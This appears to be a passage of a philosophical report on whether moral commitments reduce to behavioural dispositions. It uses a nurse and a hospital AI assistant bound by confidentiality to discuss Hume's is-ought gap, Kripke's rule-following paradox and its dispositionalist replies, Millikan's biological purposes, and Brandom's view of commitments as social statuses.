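# Can moral commitments be reduced to dispositions? Facts, norms and the is-ought problem in machine ethics

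## What a commitment is, and what Hume said about "is" and "ought"

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers in this field have long disputed how facts about how people behave relate to norms about how they ought to behave. The dispute also matters in machine ethics, the study of how computer systems might act in morally acceptable ways, because developers build such systems largely from records of what people have written, said and preferred. If a moral commitment is just a tendency to behave in certain ways, a system that has acquired the tendency has acquired the commitment, but if it is something else, a system could have the tendency in full and still lack the commitment.

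The running example in this report is a hospital ward where a nurse has promised a patient not to disclose his record to anyone who is not treating him. The ward also uses an assistant built on a language model, and the hospital has given it a written rule that forbids it to disclose records. Someone who says that the nurse is committed to silence may be describing a disposition, meaning that she tends to refuse when people ask for the record. The speaker may instead be describing a normative status, meaning that she is bound to keep silent because she gave her word and the patient can hold her to it. Or the speaker may mean that it is right for her to keep silent, which is a claim about validity, where a norm is valid if it deserves to be followed.

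A disposition and a commitment can each exist without the other. A nurse may be so shy that she never talks about patients, even when one has asked her to tell his sister how the operation went. She will keep silent, although nothing binds her to silence and the right thing would be to speak. A gossip who has promised to keep quiet about patients is bound as firmly as a discreet colleague who made the same promise. If she tells the whole canteen about a patient, she breaks her promise, and she could not break it if it had lapsed when she lost her resolve to keep it.

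Being bound to do something is harder to separate from its being right to do it, and some philosophers would object to separating them. Suppose the record shows that the patient has an infection which he is about to pass to his wife, and that he refuses to warn her. It may be right for the nurse to tell the wife. Still, the nurse gave her word, and it is natural to think that she owes the patient an explanation for breaking it, which makes sense only if the promise bound her to some degree. (Someone who thinks that a promise to do wrong never binds will say that she had no commitment.) A visitor who sees the record on an unattended screen has promised nothing and doesn't work on the ward, yet it is right for him to keep what he saw to himself. If morality binds him too, it is because silence is right, not because of anything he undertook or anything the ward expects of its staff.

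The first question is what makes it the case that the nurse has a commitment. It could be the words she spoke, her state of mind, the way the ward treats her, or perhaps a moral fact that holds regardless of all these. The second question is what justifies the commitment, meaning what reasons show that it deserves to be honoured. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992) made justification her subject in *The Sources of Normativity* and called it "the normative question".

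A theory could explain what makes something a commitment without showing that the commitment is justified. Suppose someone showed that a nurse's being bound to silence consists in the staff reproaching her when she talks and relying on her when she does not. On the next ward, the staff reproach anyone who tells a patient about a medication error, so by the same account the nurses there are bound to conceal errors. The account might be correct about both wards, but it would give no reason to keep one commitment and abolish the other. Not every philosopher separates what a commitment is from whether it is justified so sharply. In *Communicative Ethics*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) holds that agreement reached in a fair discussion only points to the truth of a factual claim, but helps to make a moral norm valid. On that view, giving reasons is part of what makes the norm valid.

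### Dispositions, statuses and reduction

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to obtain. So the nurse is disposed to silence if she would refuse when asked, even if nobody asks for thirty years.

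The analysis has well-known difficulties. A glass wrapped in packing material seems fragile even though it would not break if struck, and a gossip whose telephone is out of order is still a gossip. Defenders of the analysis reply that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. On either view, past behaviour is at best evidence of a disposition, whether it is recorded in the log of an assistant's answers or in a nurse's years of service.

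A normative status is being committed or entitled. The nurse is committed to silence, for example, and the surgeon who treats the patient is entitled to read the record. A normative attitude is taking oneself or someone else to be committed or entitled, as when the patient counts on the nurse's silence and would complain if she talked. One person's attitude can be wrong about the status. A nurse who has forgotten her promise is still bound by it, though she doesn't take herself to be, and a colleague may believe that another nurse made a promise when she never did.

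A reduction explains what one kind of fact consists in, wholly in terms of another kind. To reduce the nurse's commitment to facts about behaviour, someone would have to say what it consists in without using "bound", "owe", "entitled", "correct" or any other word that implies them. This is hard to do. *Dispositions* (Mumford 1998) treats a belief as a disposition towards appropriate behaviour when the right circumstances arise. "Appropriate" looks like a normative word. Unless one can say in other terms which behaviour is appropriate to a given belief, the account explains a state of mind partly by means of a norm, and reducing norms to dispositions of that sort would be circular. *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Robert Brandom's 2000 reply to Habermas, states that one must be able to grasp the reducing concepts first, independently of any grasp of the concepts to be reduced.

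Calling something factual is not the same as calling it reducible to non-normative facts, and much of the dispute depends on this distinction. Brandom uses "fact" to mean a true claim, and "claim" to mean what a person could state rather than the act of stating it. So if it is true that the nurse is committed to silence, it is a fact that she is. But stating this fact requires normative vocabulary, and Brandom sorts facts by the vocabulary needed to state them, much as one distinguishes physical facts from mathematical ones. For him, it is a non-normative fact that the nurse said "I promise to tell no one" at four o'clock, and a different kind of fact, a normative one, that she is committed by having said it.

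A philosopher can therefore deny that any fact corresponds to the nurse's commitment, accept the fact and reduce it, or accept the fact and refuse to reduce it. An argument against reduction does not show that there are no normative facts, and calling it a fact that the nurse is bound does not imply that her being bound consists in anything she or others do. One might object that facts in Brandom's sense are too easy to come by, since there is one for every true claim. This would hardly trouble Brandom, who writes that acknowledging such facts "comes cheaply" and that the explanatory work lies in the account of the practice of making claims. Calling the nurse's commitment a fact in this sense does not settle what makes it one.

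### Hume's paragraph

Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the idea that no amount of information about behaviour can establish an obligation. The source is *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was arguing against philosophers who held that reason alone discovers right and wrong, some of whom hoped to prove moral truths with the certainty of geometry.

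Hume's main argument against them concerns motivation. Morals move people to act and hold them back, and reason alone does neither. A person can learn by reason that something exists or how to get it, but only a passion will make her want it. Moral distinctions therefore do not derive from reason. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, regards this argument as invalid, because moral beliefs might influence conduct only with the help of an existing desire, just as beliefs about means do. A nurse's belief that she ought to keep silent might move her only because she already wants to do what she ought. If so, the influence of moral beliefs on conduct is no evidence that they come from something other than reason.

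Hume also argued by elimination. He held that the understanding only compares ideas and infers matters of fact, so if it discovers vice, vice must be either a relation or a matter of fact. To rule out relations, he described an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and destroys the parent tree. The relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, but nobody thinks the sapling guilty. Hume rejected the reply that the sapling has no will, because he thought the will was merely a different cause of the same relations. To rule out matters of fact, he asked the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object". It appears only when the reader looks inward and finds a sentiment of disapproval.

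Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought" comes at the end of the section, and he introduces it as an observation which "may, perhaps, be found of some importance". In every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for some time in the ordinary way, establishing the existence of God or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switches from "is" and "is not" to "ought" and "ought not". Hume says the change is imperceptible but of the greatest consequence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, authors must explain it and give a reason for what seems "altogether inconceivable", that this relation can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it. He thought that paying attention to this change would overturn all the common systems of morality.

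Hume's observation applies to the nurse on the ward. She said "I promise", the patient relied on her, and nurses on this ward have always kept such promises. None of these statements contains an "ought", and to conclude that she ought to keep silent, one seems to need a further premise, such as that people ought to keep their promises. This is a bridge premise, which links a descriptive claim to a normative one and so is itself normative. Adding more observations of nurses does not obviously help. In a footnote to the same section, Hume asks whether an exception to a general rule is always wrong simply because it is an exception, and he plainly expects the answer no.

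Scholars disagree about exactly what Hume claimed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no set of purely factual premises logically entails an evaluative conclusion. Other interpreters think he meant only that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning, without some feeling of approval or disapproval. They think a person who already has moral concepts from such feelings can infer particular moral conclusions from facts about what people approve of, and they point out that Hume often does so himself. The text gives some reason for caution about the logical reading, since Hume says that the step from "is" to "ought" seems inconceivable and demands a reason for it, but offers no separate proof that nobody could supply one. Whether anyone can is a question of logic with its own literature.

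The paragraph does little to rule out reduction. Pigden argues that Hume denied only that one can get from "is" to "ought" by logic, not that one can define moral terms in terms of natural facts. In the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". Similarly, just before the famous paragraph in the *Treatise*, he writes that to call an action vicious is to mean only that one's nature produces a feeling of blame on contemplating it. If Pigden is right, Hume accepted the is-ought gap (the thesis that no purely descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion) and still believed that natural facts about human sentiments make moral claims true. He also took promising to be a human invention, a convention that lets people live together. Citing Hume is therefore not enough to show that the nurse's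 commitment is something over and above the natural facts.

### The ward assistant

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing, so it learns to continue a text roughly as people would, including texts about promises and secrets. They then have people rate or compare its answers, and adjust the numbers to make the preferred sort of answer more probable. Many developers also write rules. People or other models may grade answers against these rules during training, or the model may receive them as instructions at the start of a conversation, which is how the hospital gave its assistant the rule about records. All of this shapes how the assistant would reply to a given request, and so shapes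 its dispositions. It is much less clear whether any of it places an obligation on the assistant, or only on the hospital and its staff.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does not by itself show that machines cannot be ethical, though some have thought it does. Räisänen (2023), in the master's thesis *Temporality & Choice for Answering Is/Ought -Question*, reports the argument from the work of Pertti Saariluoma, who himself regards the gap as a pseudo-problem. The argument is that artificial intelligence processes only factual information and no "ought" follows from facts, so no such system could become ethical. But in Hume's view, people do not deduce morality from facts either, since they start from sentiments. The argument therefore also has to assume that a machine has nothing that could play the role of sentiment, and Hume's paragraph does not support that assumption.

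Philosophers have taken five main positions on how tendency, obligation and rightness are related. Dispositionalists hold that the nurse's commitment consists of her tendency to keep silent and, in some versions, other people's tendencies to hold her to it. According to Brandom, commitments are statuses that exist only because the participants in a social practice take one another to be committed. Habermas objected that this treats norms too much like facts. He held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion governed by reasons. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so the nurse's silence could be right even if the whole ward thought otherwise. Expressivists deny that moral claims describe anything. In Pigden's rendering of one early version, a person who calls promise-keeping right is in effect cheering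 for it, as if she had shouted "Hurrah!"

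## The view that commitments are dispositions

Dispositionalists try to explain the nurse's commitment without supposing that anything binds her beyond how she and other people tend to behave. One advantage of this approach is that tendencies, unlike obligations, can be tested by observation. Staff on the ward can see what the nurse does when a journalist rings, and a researcher can send a language model the same request a thousand times and count the refusals. Tendencies also explain conduct, since the journalist got no information because of the nurse's tendency to refuse. And they require no facts beyond those that psychology and biology already study. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* recounts that philosophers have offered analyses of this kind for mental states, meaning, colours and goodness, and David Lewis offered one for value.

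The way people ordinarily talk about commitment also supports the dispositionalist view. If a ward sister asks whether a new nurse is really committed to confidentiality, a good answer is that the nurse has never revealed anything confidential and was furious when a porter did. This answer describes only the nurse's behaviour.

The simple form of the view is:

*S follows rule R if and only if S is disposed to act as R requires.*

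The word "requires" need not be normative, although it looks normative. If a rule is thought of as a table that pairs circumstances with actions, then acting as the rule requires is just doing the action the table lists for the circumstances. To get an account of commitment, the dispositionalist replaces "follows" with "is committed to". On this account, the nurse is committed to silence if and only if she would refuse whenever someone who is not treating the patient asked for his record.

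The shy nurse who promised nothing and the gossip who promised silence are counterexamples to this. A dispositionalist can answer them by counting more tendencies. Someone who has promised to keep quiet also tends to feel ashamed if she lets something slip, to apologise to the patient, and to accept a reproach. The shy nurse lacks these tendencies, and the gossip may have all of them. So a general argument against the view has to work however many tendencies the dispositionalist adds, and the best-known attempt starts from arithmetic.

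### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke set out a sceptical argument about what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another by a word. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, but presented it only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). The argument matters for promises because they, like words, apply to cases that the speaker never considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the same is true of beliefs, desires and intentions, since going to the theatre accords with an intention to go and staying at home does not.

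Suppose that every number a person has ever added was smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

*x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57*
*x quus y = 5, otherwise*

If she meant quus, the answer that accords with her past usage is 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so her record does not favour 125. The sceptic doesn't question her memory or her arithmetic. He lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and everything that ever went through her mind, and asks which of these facts made it true that she meant plus. Kripke agreed that the quus hypothesis is wild, but it is logically possible, so if it is false, some fact must make it false. If no fact about her made it true last year that she meant plus, none makes it true that she means plus today.

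She might answer that she learned a general method, such as counting out one heap of marbles, counting out another and then counting the two together. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as he reinterpreted "plus". He can do the same to any further instruction about how to understand "count". A mental picture does not help either, because it can be applied in more than one way. Kripke also rejected the suggestions that meaning addition by "plus" is a special experience, that we should favour addition because it is the simpler hypothesis, and that the mind grasps an abstract object which determines what "plus" means.

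The dispositional answer initially does better than these because it includes the sums she would have done as well as those she did. If someone had asked her last year for 68 + 57, she would have said 125, which rules out quus as the sceptic defined it. Kripke raised three objections to this answer, now usually called the finitude, error and normativity problems.

The finitude objection is that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic therefore redefines quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers she can add and to give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit the new function exactly as well as they fit addition, and they also fit infinitely many others that differ from addition only for pairs she cannot add.

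It is less obvious that promises can rule out more than dispositions do, because most requests for a patient's record are easy to recognise. But the hospital might ask the nurse to approve a table of anonymous statistics from which a skilled outsider could calculate the patient's diagnosis. She would approve it, since she could not do the calculation herself. If publishing the table discloses his record, her promise ruled out approving it, though none of her dispositions does. She may have promised only not to disclose anything knowingly, but her disposition to refuse the requests she recognises fits both readings of the promise, so it cannot make one of them correct.

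The error objection concerns people who are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Anyone would say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function like addition without the carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Kripke complained that the dispositional view equates performance with correctness. He also imagined a sign "\*" to which a person attaches no meaning. If determinism is true, there is still exactly one answer she would give to any question of the form "m \* n", but none of these answers is right or wrong. A settled tendency to respond is therefore not enough to make her responses right or wrong.

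Finally, the normativity objection would apply even to someone who lived forever and never made a mistake. If she means addition by "plus", she *should* answer 125, whereas a disposition implies at most that she *would*. Kripke wrote that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Some philosophers take him to mean that meaning something by a word creates an obligation to use it in a certain way, while others think he was asking for something that justifies or guides the answer. On both readings, a tendency seems to be the wrong kind of thing, because the fact that I tend to say 125 is not a reason to say it.

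### Kripke on machines

An adding machine might seem to avoid these problems, because it has no wandering thoughts and engineers know exactly how it works. If the machine embodies addition, perhaps a brain does too. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold something like this, since they compare mental states to program states that very different hardware could run. Kripke discussed the idea in a long footnote to his book and then in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his argument from a transcript of one of the lectures.

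A device with a fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it reads them digit by digit, because it only has to store the carry. No such device can multiply numbers of every length. So if multiplying means giving the right product for every pair of numbers, no real machine multiplies, and neither does a brain, because both have limited memory.

The functionalist can appeal to an idealised machine with unlimited memory, but that machine is an abstract program, and every physical device runs it imperfectly and eventually breaks down. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and zero for larger ones. N is a power of ten greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, so no one could ever tell from a machine's output whether it was multiplying or nultiplying.

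Kripke argues that a device malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to run, so malfunctioning is not a physical property of the device by itself. This is his answer to the claim that the device would give the product if it did not malfunction, and Burgess regards it as the most important point in the whole discussion. If a device returns zero for an enormous input, it has malfunctioned if it is a multiplier but not if it is a nultiplier. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, makes the same point about a computer that one day prints "5" for a large sum, which could be a broken adder or a working quadder. The question rarely comes up with ordinary computers because their designers know what they intended. Nobody's intentions would settle it for a machine that fell from the sky, and a human engineer's intentions can't settle it for the brain, since no human engineer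 designed it.

The dependence on intentions is also a problem for ordinary computers. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the argument to them and raises the question of which user gets to stipulate what a machine computes. Suppose a visitor to the ward poses as a doctor and the assistant gives him a record. The assistant has failed by the hospital's rule, but it may have done well by the aim of continuing a text as people would, since many people would have believed him. One could know everything about how the assistant tends to respond and still not know which standard to apply.

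Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of how physical systems compute functions needs only a small and natural addition to escape Kripke's criticisms, and that this addition does not make the account circular. One could try to supply such an addition by describing the working conditions in purely physical terms, for example that no gear slips, the voltage stays within a certain range, and someone adds memory whenever it runs out. The laws of nature then determine what the machine would print for any input, and one can state these conditions without mentioning multiplication.

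A description like this would avoid circularity, but it would not explain why these conditions set the standard. A slipping gear is a physical condition too, and the laws of nature also determine what the machine would print if the gear slipped. An engineer might accept that the machine computes different functions relative to different sets of conditions. That seems harmless for a calculator, but it is much harder to accept that the nurse is bound to silence relative to one description of her and free to talk relative to another. The debate about machines continues, and *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) uses the argument against the view that something could follow logical and mathematical rules by virtue of its physical properties alone.

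### Attempts to repair the analysis

Dispositionalists about human beings also often appeal to ideal conditions. They say a person means addition because she would give the sum if she had enough time, memory and attention. If this worked, it would answer both the finitude objection and the error objection.

Simon Blackburn answered the objection that dispositions are finite by pointing out that even a glass is disposed to break if struck at any of infinitely many places and times, including on Alpha Centauri, where nobody could get it intact. Similarly, he suggested, a person's answer to a sum too large for her to work out is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she is disposed to use. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add the very largest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.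 With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not show that she has the potential to be a world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that a situation in which she has such a brain is too remote from her actual one to show what she is disposed to do now.

Errors threaten to make the dispositional analysis circular. It is reasonable to require that Smith be awake and sober, but he forgets to carry even then. To exclude his answer, one would have to add that he is not making a mistake. But a mistake is an answer that doesn't accord with what he means, and what he means is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Some dispositionalists think they can specify the circumstances without this circularity. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* attempts to do so for the concept "and". On its account,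 a person possesses the concept if she would infer according to certain rules under certain counterfactual circumstances. "And" is probably one of the easier cases because it has so few rules.

C. B. Martin and John Heil (1998) questioned the debate's underlying assumption that having a disposition is just a matter of what would happen in certain circumstances. The wrapped glass is fragile although it would not break. For Martin and Heil, a disposition is a real state of a thing, a power to do endlessly many things even if something always prevents them. Someone who has mastered addition would then have a power that covers every sum, and her short life and small memory would merely stop her from exercising most of it. This mainly addresses the problem of finitude, but it could also address the problem of error if mistakes happen when something interferes with the power. Heil (2005) later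 warned that philosophers' assumptions about dispositions are "far from innocent" and restrict the answers they are willing to consider.

The trouble with comparing a brain's limits to the packing around a glass is that nobody can remove the limits. They are lasting features of the person, just as the supposed power is. Smith's habit of forgetting to carry may be equally permanent. If so, it is unclear why we should say that he has a power to add that his habit interferes with, rather than a power to do sums without carrying that nothing interferes with. Even if Martin and Heil are right about what powers are, we still need an account of which power Smith has. The *Notes* credit Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird (2008) with a powerful critique of Martin and Heil's defence.

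Jared Warren (2020) tried to build unlimited dispositions, which he called composite dispositions, out of limited ones. A person can have a composite disposition to do a task that is too long for her to finish, provided she is disposed to take each of its steps. In long addition, for example, each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A competent child is disposed to handle all 200 correctly, and these cases fix the sum of any two numbers, so she doesn't need an impossibly large brain to have a disposition to add numbers of any size.

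This answers the problem of finitude more convincingly than imagining an enormous brain does, but the child also has to go on in the same way from column to column. Everything she does in the columns she can reach fits the rule "treat each column like this", but it also fits "treat each column like this up to column N, and then write 5". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about Blackburn, who took for granted the idea of using a procedure, which is already a case of following a rule. Warren himself accepted that solving the problem of finitude, understood as a problem about which function a person means, depends on solving the problem of error.

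To account for error, Warren proposed that someone means addition if, in normal situations, she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or a bad hangover. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to sums tends towards zero as she answers more questions, where "wrong" just means "other than the sum". Warren defined these conditions without referring to meaning, so he could claim that the account is not circular.

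Critics object that someone could satisfy all of these conditions and still mean some function like quus, in which case her answers would be consistently wrong. They argue that Warren could exclude this only by stipulating that she means addition. This may be too quick, because Warren is proposing that meaning addition *consists in* having the disposition, so the critics are describing a possibility that he denies. Smith is a more serious problem for him. Smith is clear-headed, his disposition is as stable as anyone's, and the account seems to imply that he means something other than addition. Warren could accept this, and that might even be sensible if nothing ever led Smith to correct himself. But a dispositionalist about commitments cannot say the equivalent about a nurse who reveals patients' secrets whenever she is sober and well rested, because no one would conclude that she must have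 promised something else.

### Biological purposes

Ruth Millikan agreed with Kripke that dispositions cannot supply a standard. She argued that adding people's tendency to correct themselves would not help, because people are also disposed to miscorrect themselves and to accept wrong corrections from others. Her solution, in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), replaces dispositions with biological purposes. Roughly, a mechanism's purpose is whatever it did in the past that explains why mechanisms of its kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helps explain why hearts still exist.

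Her main example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females by turning away from them and accelerating in a straight line. The size of his turn is the angle at which the target appears on his retina, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. A target at 60 degrees that moves across the retina at 100 degrees per second therefore requires a turn of 130 degrees. If no female in history had ever happened to cross a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one particular direction, past behaviour would fit this hoverfly rule and equally fit a "quoverfly" rule that tells him to stay put in that range. Millikan allows that all normal males might have a blind spot there, so that their dispositions fitted the quoverfly rule better. Their purpose would still be to follow the hoverfly rule, because following it enabled their ancestors to mate, and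 the extra clause about staying put explains none of that success.

This account addresses finitude, since a mechanism's past successes can support a rule that covers cases which have never arisen. It also addresses error. A blind hoverfly has no disposition to turn at the right angle, but doing so is still one of his purposes, so he can fail at it. The account partly addresses normativity, because a purpose is a standard that an animal may or may not meet.

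The purposes need not be innate. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid anything that tastes like soap. Millikan holds that the rat has acquired the purpose of following the rule "Do not eat what tastes like soap", even if no rat has followed that rule before. She thinks that what a person means by "plus" similarly results from general human learning mechanisms and training in arithmetic.

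Her solution assumes that the quoverfly rule is more complicated than the hoverfly rule in itself, not just in our way of describing it. David Lewis made a related assumption when he proposed that people mean addition because it is more natural than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Burgess doubts, more basically, that natural selection produces purposes at all. In his view, a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood, but not that it is for pumping blood.

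Even if Millikan is right, dispositionalism does not follow, because purposes depend on history, and two animals could have exactly the same dispositions but different purposes. She offers a different reduction, to purposes, which does not fit moral commitments very well. Millikan points out that fulfilling a biological purpose is not always good for the animal, and there is no reason to expect it to be morally right either. Spreading news about other people may well have helped our ancestors, but it would still be wrong for the nurse to do it. If a nurse promises silence while planning to sell the record, keeping silent need not be among her purposes, learned or innate, but her promise still binds her. One might look instead for a purpose in the practice of promising, which perhaps survives because promises let people rely on one another. This is a better approach, but it places the standard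 outside the individual nurse.

### Does meaning bind anyone?

Another response, which Anandi Hattiangadi defends in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), is to deny that meaning is normative in the sense that the normativity objection requires. Nearly everyone accepts that words have conditions of correct use. For example, "green" applies correctly to a lime but not to a ripe tomato. But the existence of a standard doesn't imply that anyone ought to meet it. A person who calls a ripe tomato green to win a bet has used the word incorrectly. If she ought not to have done so, that is presumably because she ought not to cheat, and the meaning of "green" need not have obliged her to do anything.

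If Hattiangadi is right, a theory of meaning only has to explain what makes some uses correct and others incorrect, so the dispositionalist no longer has to derive an "ought" from a disposition. That would remove the normativity objection but not the objections from finitude and error. Hattiangadi herself opposes reduction. In a 2024 paper, she argues that facts about meaning and thought do not even supervene on physical facts, so they could differ while all the physical facts stayed the same.

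The response helps explain one part of a moral commitment, its content. The content of a promise determines what would count as keeping it, and can be described without implying that anyone ought to do anything. For example, "She will tell no one who is not treating him" divides possible futures into those in which the nurse keeps silent and those in which she doesn't. A dispositionalist who solved the problems of finitude and error could perhaps explain this part.

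But the nurse is also obliged to keep silent, which makes her promise different from a prediction. One can talk about the meaning of "green" while denying that the word obliges anybody to do anything, but it is hard to see what is left of the nurse's commitment if her promise does not oblige her to do anything. A dispositionalist could say that she ought to keep silent only if she wants people to trust her. In that case, a nurse who stopped caring about trust would be released from her promises, and the patient would have no complaint against her. So the normativity objection may fail against dispositional theories of meaning and still succeed against dispositional theories of moral commitment.

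### The nurse who sometimes gossips

Suppose now that the nurse, who sincerely promised to keep her patient's secret without exceptions, tells one friend about him over dinner on Fridays and tells nobody else. The simple analysis fails here as it does with Smith. Her behavior perfectly fits the rule "tell no one except this friend on Fridays". If her dispositions determine her commitment, she is committed to that rule and has never broken her word.

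Looking for ideal conditions helps only if something is interfering with her. If she talks because of the wine, one might say that her commitment is what she would do when sober. If she talks just as freely when sober, the dispositionalist has to find some other interference, such as weakness of will or too much affection for her friend. But her affection counts as interference on Fridays only because she ought to keep quiet, since nobody calls it interference when it makes her drive across town to see the friend who is ill.

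Her feelings of guilt are better evidence. Perhaps she lies awake on Friday nights and resolves never to do it again, which suggests that she thinks she is bound by a rule without exceptions. These feelings are dispositions too, and a good dispositional account would include them. But they can fade. After ten years of doing this every Friday, she might feel nothing, and the patient would have as much reason to complain as he did in the first week. If fading guilt could cancel a promise, people who stopped feeling guilty about breaking their promises would no longer be bound by them.

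The nurse's dispositions still matter. In one ordinary sense, "committed" comes in degrees, and a nurse who talks about patients every Friday is less committed to confidentiality than one who never does. Dispositional accounts fit this sense well because it concerns how firmly she sticks to something, which a hospital wants to know before giving her access to the records. But what she is committed to does not become weaker or narrower as her resolve declines. We have to know what she promised before we can describe Friday's conversation as a lapse.

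A dispositionalist can still appeal to how other people would react, such as the patient who would protest and the colleagues who would reproach the nurse. Their reactions can persist after her guilt has gone, which explains how she can remain bound. But colleagues can be mistaken too. They might be disposed to overlook what she says on Fridays because she is popular, or to reproach her for talking to the surgeon who is treating the patient. Brandom also looks for commitments in social practice, but he denies that regularities in what people do could settle what is correct. Including the whole ward gives the dispositionalist many more facts about how people would respond, but some of those responses would be wrong, and the dispositionalist still has to say what makes them wrong.

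## The view that commitments are statuses in a social practice

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that being committed is a social status, somewhat like being married. A person is married because she and other people did things that count as marrying, and those things count only because people treat them that way. A medical examination would not reveal that she is married, and her behaviour might not either.

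The book is mainly a theory of meaning. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, contrasts it with the traditional approach, which explains meaning through representation, the relation between a picture and what it pictures. He starts from reasoning instead. On his view, inferentialism, a claim's meaning lies in what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that a scarf is red commits herself to its being coloured and not blue, and she would not understand the word "red" if she could not see this.

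Brandom developed inferentialism from the work of Wilfrid Sellars. A parrot can squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but it hasn't claimed that anything is red, because it does not treat its squawk as ruling out "blue" or as a reason for anything. Likewise, a toddler who repeats "I promise" has not promised anything if he cannot yet tell keeping his word from breaking it. Brandom thinks we can only describe what the parrot and the toddler lack in normative terms. To understand a claim, one has to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

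### Why rules and regularities are not enough

A person can be bound even when no rule tells her what to do, because she can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly without a further rule that tells her how to apply it. Suppose a hospital's rule forbids disclosing a record to anyone who is not treating the patient, and a physiotherapist who is due to see a patient next week asks a nurse for his record. The nurse has to decide whether the physiotherapist is already treating him, and she could get this wrong. A second rule might say that anyone with an appointment counts as treating the patient, but then she has to decide whether an appointment still counts if the patient has asked to cancel it. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule, she could never apply any.

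Sellars used a version of this argument in 1954 against the idea that people learn a language by learning to obey its rules, since they would already need a language to understand the rules. Brandom also finds the argument in Wittgenstein, and concludes that explicit rules depend on "primitive correctnesses of performance implicit in practice". People can tell correct from incorrect ways of doing something before anyone has put the difference into words, much as they can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, points out that Boghossian, who is not a follower of Brandom, also accepts that people must follow some rules blindly to stop the regress.

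The regress argument shows that not every norm is an explicit rule, but it leaves open what the other norms are. Brandom objects to identifying them with regularities, such as whatever nurses on a ward regularly do, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. Suppose nurses on the ward have refused four hundred requests for a patient's record from people who were not treating him, none of whom was a bishop. Their refusals fit the pattern "refuse everyone who is not treating him" and the pattern "refuse everyone who is not treating him, except bishops" equally well. If a nurse now gives the record to a bishop who is not treating him, she breaks the first pattern but continues the second. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing oddly shaped electoral districts to get a desired result.

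The argument resembles the one about plus and quus, and Brandom objects, as Kripke did, that if dispositions set the standard, nobody could make a mistake. In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) thinks Brandom dismisses dispositionalism too quickly. This objection is quick, because Warren and others do not count everything a person is disposed to do as right. But Brandom also extends the gerrymandering objection from people's actions to their reactions to each other. Four hundred reproaches fit as many patterns as four hundred refusals do, so a regularity in the reproaches cannot determine what the nurses were supposed to do either. This extension later causes trouble for Brandom's own theory.

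### Keeping score

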